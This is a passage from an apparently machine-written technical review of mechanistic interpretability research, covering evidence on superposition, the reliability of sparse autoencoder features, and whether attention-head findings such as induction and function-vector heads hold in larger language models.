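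Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that the resulting subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting into near-duplicates. They also used the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons. In the attention layers, some subcomponents had a clear function but spanned several heads, which adds to the evidence that a single head isn't always the right unit of analysis.

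Linsefors points out that the MLPs have fewer live VPD subcomponents than neurons. VPD allows more subcomponents than this, so if a layer computed more functions than it had neurons, training should have produced more live ones. The count therefore suggests that the neurons are not in superposition.

One also has to compare the count with the stream's width, $d$. A matrix that reads from the stream has rank at most $d$, so $d$ subcomponents are always enough to rebuild it exactly. If a layer has more than $d$ live subcomponents that read from the stream, but fewer of them than neurons, it reads from more directions than the stream has dimensions without overloading its neurons. Linsefors's view predicts this pattern.

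A 67-million-parameter model trained on varied text should be short of capacity, so it is a reasonable place to look for neurons in superposition. But a model this small may never learn many of the rare facts and names that larger models know, and rare features are the most likely to share neurons. VPD might also miss a subcomponent that matters once in a million tokens, much as a sparse autoencoder misses rare concepts. The count is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about production models until someone repeats it at a larger scale.

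### More facts than neurons

Linsefors devotes a section of the post to the objection that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why this doesn't settle whether superposition occurs. It gives a formula for an MLP that stores a list of facts without training and works for factual recall inside a transformer block. The MLP needs on the order of $F\log F$ parameters for $F$ facts, which is the best possible rate, and earlier experiments found that language models store facts at close to this rate.

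The number of parameters therefore sets the limit, and an MLP has thousands of parameters per neuron. One MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has about 176 million parameters. If the constant in the formula were one and the logarithm were base 2, that would be enough for about 8 million facts, or more than 500 per neuron.

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" links an input to an output. The model can produce the right output by combining many neurons, each of which also helps with other facts, without needing a separate direction for each fact. One could call this superposition of facts in the weights, but it doesn't require more features than neurons.

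### Are the overlaps arbitrary?

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai et al., ICLR 2026) reports that pairs of SAE features that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly carry over between architectures and training methods. This is evidence against Cammarata's main objection to superposition, which is that it would make networks combine unrelated things arbitrarily. If the combinations were arbitrary, two models trained separately should usually end up with different ones.

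They also used this interference to influence models. For example, they steered a model along a "Beethoven" direction while it completed a sentence about trying a new recipe. In most cases, models shown the two features of such a pair did not identify any connection between them.

Shared overlaps probably reflect something in the training text, as the overlap between the directions for "Christmas" and "December" did in small networks. They support the claim that features overlap, but are evidence against the arbitrary packing that Cammarata rejects. However, the summary of the work gives no figures, and the method relies on SAEs, which might introduce similar overlaps when trained on similar text.

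A more basic problem is that counting feature directions makes sense only if features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but produce an unrelated third behaviour when added together. If strength can change what a direction means, a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions without overlapping directions.

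Hewitt optimised these vectors to produce these effects, so they show how a model can respond to an unusual input. The model may never use one direction for four purposes on ordinary text. Still, the vectors are a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a feature is a single direction.

### Neurons needed per token

Some of the newest evidence concerns how many neurons a model uses at once. Tigges and colleagues had measured this in only one model, where switching off most expert neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by at most the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense (without experts), and six had mixture-of-experts layers.

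| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

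Neither figure measures superposition directly. The falling share means that larger models use their neurons more selectively, which could support the view that neurons are readable. But the rising number could count against that view, because an auditor has to account for 20 times as many neurons to explain one token.

Much of the rise in Gemma 3 comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number of neurons needed per layer grew about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, while the residual stream became about eight times wider, from 640 to 5,376 dimensions. So each layer of the largest model needs slightly fewer neurons relative to the width of the stream.

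The 2.9% limit may also exaggerate the rise, because larger models have a lower loss and are therefore allowed a smaller increase in nats. If a model's loss is 3 nats, it can rise by 0.087 nats, but if it is 2 nats, it can rise by only 0.058. Using a fixed limit in nats would show how much this matters.

The model's 286,000 neurons can't all write equally strong signals in unrelated directions to its 5,376-dimensional residual stream. If they did, their combined interference would be about $\sqrt{286{,}000/5{,}376} \approx 7$ times as large as any one signal. So most of them must write weakly, or groups of them must write related signals. Even if each neuron has a clear function, the features in the stream are unlikely to match neurons one to one.

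In mixture-of-experts models, the router can make a neuron look more specialised than it is. If the router sends one expert mostly computer code, a neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on code, even if it would respond just as strongly to recipes. The study is inneratom-ai's first post on LessWrong and appeared only on 28 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the results. The group has invited criticism, especially from Goodfire.

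### Measurements that would settle it

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's "core hypotheses". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the evidence for it as indirect and mainly based on the success of SAEs. That success is hard to interpret, partly because SAEs trained on random networks can also produce readable features.

For the residual stream, researchers could extend the perturbation experiment to more directions than the stream has dimensions. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models already tested, has 2,048 dimensions. Researchers could choose 5,000 concepts in advance, have a language model write contrasting prompts for each, and test a large sample of pairs. They would also have to show that the concepts are distinct and that the model uses each direction on ordinary text. If well over 2,048 directions passed, the result would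 be hard to explain without superposition.

The most useful experiment on neurons would be to train several language models on the same text, with the same stream width but different numbers of neurons. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models covered broader concepts. Finding the same in language models would support his account, whereas finding more neurons that combine unrelated things would support superposition. Researchers could also run VPD on each model. If Linsefors is right, there should be fewer live MLP subcomponents than neurons, even in the models with the fewest neurons.

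Researchers should also look for circuits in which a later neuron reads a feature from a weighted combination of earlier neurons, none of which represents the feature individually. Cammarata could not find any in InceptionV1. A few examples would show only that such circuits are possible. If they were common for features representing rare names and facts, Linsefors's claim about neurons would be wrong where superposition is most likely.

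## Do learned dictionaries recover what the model uses?

SAEs supply much of the evidence for superposition in language models, so it matters whether the directions they find are ones the model uses. Templeton and colleagues could not determine this for Claude 3 Sonnet because they had no rigorous way to test whether their features captured what the model computes.

### What an SAE leaves out

One test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. If the reconstruction omits something the model needs, the loss rises. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered":

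$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point, which makes $L_{\text{zero}}$ so high that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The SAE that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute still recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure the more natural measure.

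To see how both can be true, suppose that a family of models has a loss proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute. The full model has a loss of 2 nats, and zeroing the stream raises it to 12, about the same as guessing evenly among 160,000 tokens. The equivalent share of compute is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}}{2}\right)^{-20}.$$

| Loss recovered | Loss with the SAE | Equivalent training compute |
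|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.10 | 38% |
| 97.6% | 2.24 | 10% |
| 95% | 2.50 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.03% |

The compute figure can mislead in the other direction by making modest damage seem severe, because small improvements in loss take a great deal of compute late in training. Converting loss to compute also requires a reliable scaling curve, which outsiders rarely have for a production model.

The GPT-4 figure is for one SAE at one layer. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several SAEs, and their errors can accumulate. Researchers therefore often keep each SAE's error as an extra, unexplained part of the circuit. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed these parts from the residual stream, which means the circuits had depended on something that no feature described.

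SAEs minimise squared error, so they favour directions that vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Braun and colleagues found a high-variance direction that had no measurable effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent it, while an SAE trained end to end, to preserve the model's output, used two.

Conversely, a small part of the activation can have a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to split the directions for concepts into two components. One, made up of a few directions linked to words the model might produce, typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance and still miss the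 part that most affects the answer.

### Absorption

A feature can match its label on almost every example and still miss some for no obvious reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B. It was active on words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

On "short", a feature for the word itself was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Ablating this feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but ablating it after the researchers had removed only its S component had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

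The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $s$ and $t$ be directions of length one, at right angles, for "starts with S" and "short". The activation on "short" is then $s + t$, and two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features active on "short" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | One with direction $s$, one with direction $t$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| Absorption | One with direction $s + t$ | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

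The second dictionary detects the general feature with the vector $s - t$. The dot product is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short", so the general feature doesn't activate on "short". Training favours this dictionary because it has the lower penalty and the same accuracy. The two directions are orthogonal and the dictionary has room for both, so absorption can happen without superposition.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. An auditor could therefore rely on a deception feature that fails to activate on one kind of deception because that kind has its own feature. The auditor would not see this gap by looking at the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

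However, the measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on hand-chosen thresholds. The dictionary also retains the information, so an auditor could recover it by examining related features together. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cases where a feature is only partly absorbed or several other features share its role.

Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, address the problem during training. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation alone, so general features can't rely on specific ones to fill their gaps. But Shi and colleagues point out that this imposes a hierarchy in advance, which may not be the one the model uses.

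### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it with a different random seed and check whether the same features return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and saw the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

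On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. The descriptions of unstable features were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

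Individual unstable features rarely returned, but as a group they covered a similar part of the residual stream in each run. This could happen if the model stores many features in few dimensions. If 20 features lie in a single plane, for example, an SAE can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and its random start influences which set it finds. The researchers tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time.

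This makes the instability less worrying, because the SAEs recover information from the same region even when they divide it into different features. But in GPT-2 that region's effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's, so knowing the region only slightly narrows down where the information is. A label for a feature in one SAE also may not apply to another SAE.

The type of SAE makes a difference too:

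| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. This method requires several training runs, which would take a lot of compute for a production model.

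### Readable features from random networks

An SAE's features may all have clear descriptions that predict when they are active, but this is weak evidence that the model uses them if the same method works equally well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting SAE features scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

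A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find features that come from the text rather than from training. A similar control on the one-layer model of 2023 had separated the trained model from a version with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues also found that small random models scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

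The features did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the features that recur across seeds largely disappeared, though the descriptions could still score well. The random-network result therefore shows that a good description score does not prove a feature is genuine, but not that features from trained models are spurious.

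Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In their mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
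| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, the "near-random" directions could have learned a good deal despite this restriction. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, because the rest of it can point anywhere at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the directions fixed completely, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, and its fact-editing score was 0.57 to 0.62.

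Even so, an SAE with completely fixed directions detected concepts about as well as an ordinary one in some settings. Among more than 70,000 directions, some will match a given concept by chance. In a more specific causal test, however, Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with fixed directions was markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

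Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

This test may be harder than the real task, because the typical interference is $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in a 4,096-dimensional stream. Even so, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK, which lets the number of active features vary between tokens, recovered three features out of 3,200. Both explained a substantial share of the variance, so explained variance alone can't establish that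 a dictionary is right.

### Detecting, steering and editing

SAEs could be useful tools even if their features were not the ones the model uses. For concepts that researchers can name in advance, simpler methods have mostly done better. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations, beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent.

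Shi and colleagues describe two broader comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions where SAEs might have had an advantage, such as little training data, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE features did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets, but worse on average under every condition. Combining the two didn't consistently help.

The other comparison, the AxBench benchmark, covered 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It scored steering from 0 to 2, based on whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. Prompting scored 0.894, a small form of fine-tuning scored 0.543, the average difference between examples with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165.

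Part of the weakness came from AxBench's use of automatic labels to choose features. These labels mostly describe what activates a feature and may reveal little about its effect on the output. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and label features, steering with SAEs came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still fell short of prompting.

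A probe can only detect something its designer thought to look for, whereas an SAE can reveal something unexpected. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicted people's professions. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A person inspected the 67 SAE features in Pythia-70M that affected the classifier's answers and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%. Removing the same number of random features had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 18% to 50%.

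Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, answered all 129 two-choice questions in one test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The feature clearly affected these answers, but the researchers did not report broad tests of what else suppressing it changed.

These results only partly settle whether SAEs recover the features the model uses. A probe can outperform an SAE just because it has labels, even if the SAE has found those features. And an SAE feature can be useful for influencing the model's behaviour even if the model divides the same information differently.

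### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts seem to need more than the single direction that an SAE gives each feature. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle suits quantities that repeat, because the last value leads back to the first. If day $n$ is at an angle of $360° \times n/7$, adding three days is a rotation of about 154°, and moving one day on from Sunday leads to Monday.

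In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. This shows that the circle carries information the model uses, but the model may not calculate by rotating it. GPT-2 small also had clear circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists suggest that the circle could also come from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

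The best example from a production model is how Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps text at a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of the residual stream.

If character counts lie on a suitable curve, a single neuron can detect a narrow range of them. Each count is the furthest point in its own direction, so a threshold can exclude counts that aren't close to it. If the counts lay on a straight line, the neuron could detect "more than 40 characters" but not "about 40", because larger counts would activate it even more.

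A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. In a simplified version, the current count $c$ and the line width $w$ are at angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ on a circle. An attention head's QK circuit can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\Delta$ before taking the dot product, which gives

$$\cos(\theta_w - \theta_c - \Delta).$$

This is largest when the gap between the angles is $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ corresponds to five characters, the head responds most strongly when the line has five characters left.

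An SAE breaks such a curve into pieces. One feature might be active from 35 to 45 characters and the next from 40 to 50. Each description would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from the list that the model has a single quantity it can shift and compare. Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE. The SAEs used many more features to describe a curve than they needed to span its dimensions. Most represented calendar years with some features for the last digit and others for the decade.

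The pieces may still be useful, and researchers can try to put them back together. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features tend to be active together. This separated the groups for colours, days and temperatures, whereas comparing the features' directions had not.

### What bigger dictionaries fix

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* fits the unexplained share of the variance with

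$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317},$$

where $N$ is the number of features. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 20% for 16 million. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might get below it. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results. The tokens that small dictionaries reconstruct badly tend to be difficult for large ones too.

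A larger dictionary also helps with rare concepts, as with the London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet, and with hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges correlated ones. Absorption, however, was more common in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs, and its average rate reached about 35% in some of them. A larger dictionary can simply split a curve into more pieces. The random-network problem persisted in a small Pythia model when Heap and colleagues varied dictionary size eightfold.

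A larger dictionary can also list more features than the data contains. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower training loss than the best two-feature dictionary for a wide range of sparsity penalties. Some learned features are combinations of simpler ones. Researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of an existing one and found that the feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

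*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) adds terms to the dictionary for combinations of features, which cut the reconstruction error by 41% in OpenLLaMA-3B. In an earlier version of the method, about 95% of the correction came from its linear part, which a much larger SAE might also learn. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) adjusts the language model to suit the SAE. This can reduce the damage, but a good fit to the adjusted model isn't evidence that the dictionary recovers what the original model uses.

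### What would show that a dictionary is right

A convincing dictionary would need features that recur across seeds and a clear advantage over random controls. Its features would also have to be active when the model uses the concept, which a matching direction doesn't guarantee. In an artificial setting, Bal found that an SAE closely matched the directions of 22 real features, but two of the matching SAE features were never active when the real feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number rose to as many as 17.

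The most demanding test is to predict the effect of an intervention before trying it. Anthropic's May 2026 circuits update includes a small version of this test. Researchers took ten groups of three to five similar-looking transcoder features and asked a language model which feature in each group would steer a prompt in a given way. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

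| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based only on activating text were barely better than guessing, although most labels for SAE features rely on that text. Knowing which later features each feature affected helped more. With only ten groups, the differences are uncertain, but the test measures what an auditor needs to know. A stronger version would use hundreds of features, fix the predictions in advance, and include neurons and random directions for comparison. If SAE features allowed much better predictions than both alternatives, that would be good evidence that the features correspond to parts the model uses.

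## Do findings about attention heads hold as models grow?

Most detailed studies of specialised heads use small models. Saying that a finding "holds" in a larger model can mean that the same kind of head exists there, that the model depends on the head as much, or that the head does only that job. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

Heads in two models can be "the same kind of head" in several senses. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) lists five: the heads can do the same thing, develop at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, work with similar components, or occupy similar regions of the weights. Most studies check only whether the heads do the same thing.

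### The same roles, filled by different heads

Model size seems to have little influence on when induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context size predicts when the heads appear.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared whole circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open research models trained on the same data. On sentences like "John gave a drink to", every model from 160 million parameters up used name movers, and S-inhibition heads directed the name movers' attention, much as in GPT-2 small.

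The individual heads were less stable than the roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance hardly changed. The same role can also help in one model family and hurt in another. Copy-suppression heads lower the scores of names that appeared earlier. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance by suppressing the correct name, "Mary", but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong name, "John".

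Larger models had circuits with more components (the correlation was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task). However, all but the smallest model ended up about equally good at these tasks, so the comparison can't show what happens to heads when a larger model learns to do something a smaller one can't.

Some evidence suggests that larger models share head roles too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from three families. All four had heads that marked the boundaries between parts of a logic problem, heads that moved information within an expression, and heads that looked up facts. The analysis covered only problems that a model solved in both an original and an altered version, which were about a third to three quarters of the total.

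*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that what it calls retrieval-transition heads also appear in Qwen-2.5 32B and in Phi-3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 42 billion parameters. But it shows the 50 highest-scoring heads in each model, and a ranking would produce a top 50 even if none of those heads had a distinct role. Ablating them would be a better test.

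### How many heads does induction need?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports that a circuit of three to six heads was necessary for induction in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters.

Xu first measures how much each head's output varies with the text. If $p_i$ is the share of the squared variation along direction $i$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

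A head whose output always points the same way scores 1, and one whose output varies equally along four directions scores 4. Xu then looks for heads that give the right token at least 50 times the attention it would get from an even spread, or about 20% of the head's attention in a text of 256 tokens. Xu ablates those heads and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

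| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The accuracies were very low even before the ablation. OLMo 1B completed only 20 of the 2,000 random sequences correctly, and only one afterwards. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost three quarters as much damage as removing the chosen heads. The difference was clearer on ordinary text, where removing the chosen heads did 7.5 times as much damage as removing random ones.

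The range of sizes is also narrower than it sounds. The 7-billion-parameter model is OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters on each token, and the 51-million-parameter model did a different task, retrieving a code word. Pythia 410M needed 11 heads, not three to six. Removing its three most obvious induction heads left some of its induction ability intact, and accuracy fell to zero only when all 11 were removed. Labelling each head by its main behaviour would have missed one of the 11, which attended mainly to the first token of the text, yet removing that head alone halved the model's induction accuracy.

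Xu's other main finding, that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, is based on three models with 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. In each, Xu took roughly the top 21% of heads by the variation measure and counted how many fitted a known type, so the result could not have exceeded about 21%. The types were also broad, and half of the classified heads in the smallest model attended mainly to the current token. A related count, of heads that attend to the induction target more than expected by chance, gave 4.7%, 25.8% and 27.3% in the three models in the table. Xu accepts that the share is not universal, and it is not evidence about production models.

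*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about how much induction depends on a few heads. It measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block is repeated. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. The smallest effects were in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other heads made up for the loss.

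The two results are less contradictory than they look. Xu removed every head above a threshold, while the other experiment always removed five, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. A model can also stop ranking the right token first while still giving it a much higher probability than before. But the comparison suggests that a small, fixed set of heads describes induction less well as models gain more heads.

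### Function-vector heads

Induction copies a token that has already appeared, but much of what people want from a language model is more abstract. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late", which appears nowhere in the prompt. This is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few solved examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer reveal the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the model becomes more likely to give the right answer, the head was carrying information about the task. For a head $a$ with average output $\bar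 a^{\,t}$ on task $t$, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$.

On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. In GPT-J, however, only three heads had both a relatively large effect on the task and a high induction score on random tokens.

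Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

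Because of this correlation, some of the damage from ablating induction heads might come from heads that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

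The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because their score measures whether a head improves few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing the ablations on tasks other than those used to find the heads. The bias also can't explain why removing the purer induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

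The trend with size is less certain. Ten of the 12 models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and one of the two larger ones, Llama 2 7B, had unusually low function-vector scores. The gap in damage between the ablations grew with model size, but the scores showed no clear trend.

### What this did to the earlier account

Olsson and colleagues based their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning on the difference between a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that this measure and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

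The earlier result can still hold as a claim about using repetition in a long text, but it doesn't explain few-shot learning. Induction heads also remain important for literal copying, as in the ordered-recall experiment.

The same distinction weakens an early result from a much larger model. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They estimated each head's importance on 14 tasks and found that they could remove about 70% of the heads with little loss of accuracy. The important heads were similar across tasks and overlapped with the induction heads. But function-vector heads had not yet been identified, so the researchers could not check whether the overlap came from heads that score high on both the induction and function-vector measures. The study is good evidence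 that induction heads exist in a model of this size, but weaker evidence that they drive its few-shot learning.

It is also unclear whether a function-vector head has only one function. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads after about 16,000 (roughly 34 billion). Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that these heads switch from induction to a more effective mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt think the damage from removing function-vector heads with low induction scores counts against this, but that result concerns other heads, so it doesn't show what the former induction heads do now.

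Some function-vector heads counteract others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function-vector heads in three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, into "writers" and "cancellers". The paper used only two artificial rule-following tasks, but its results suggest that a high score doesn't fully describe a head.

### Retrieval heads in three models

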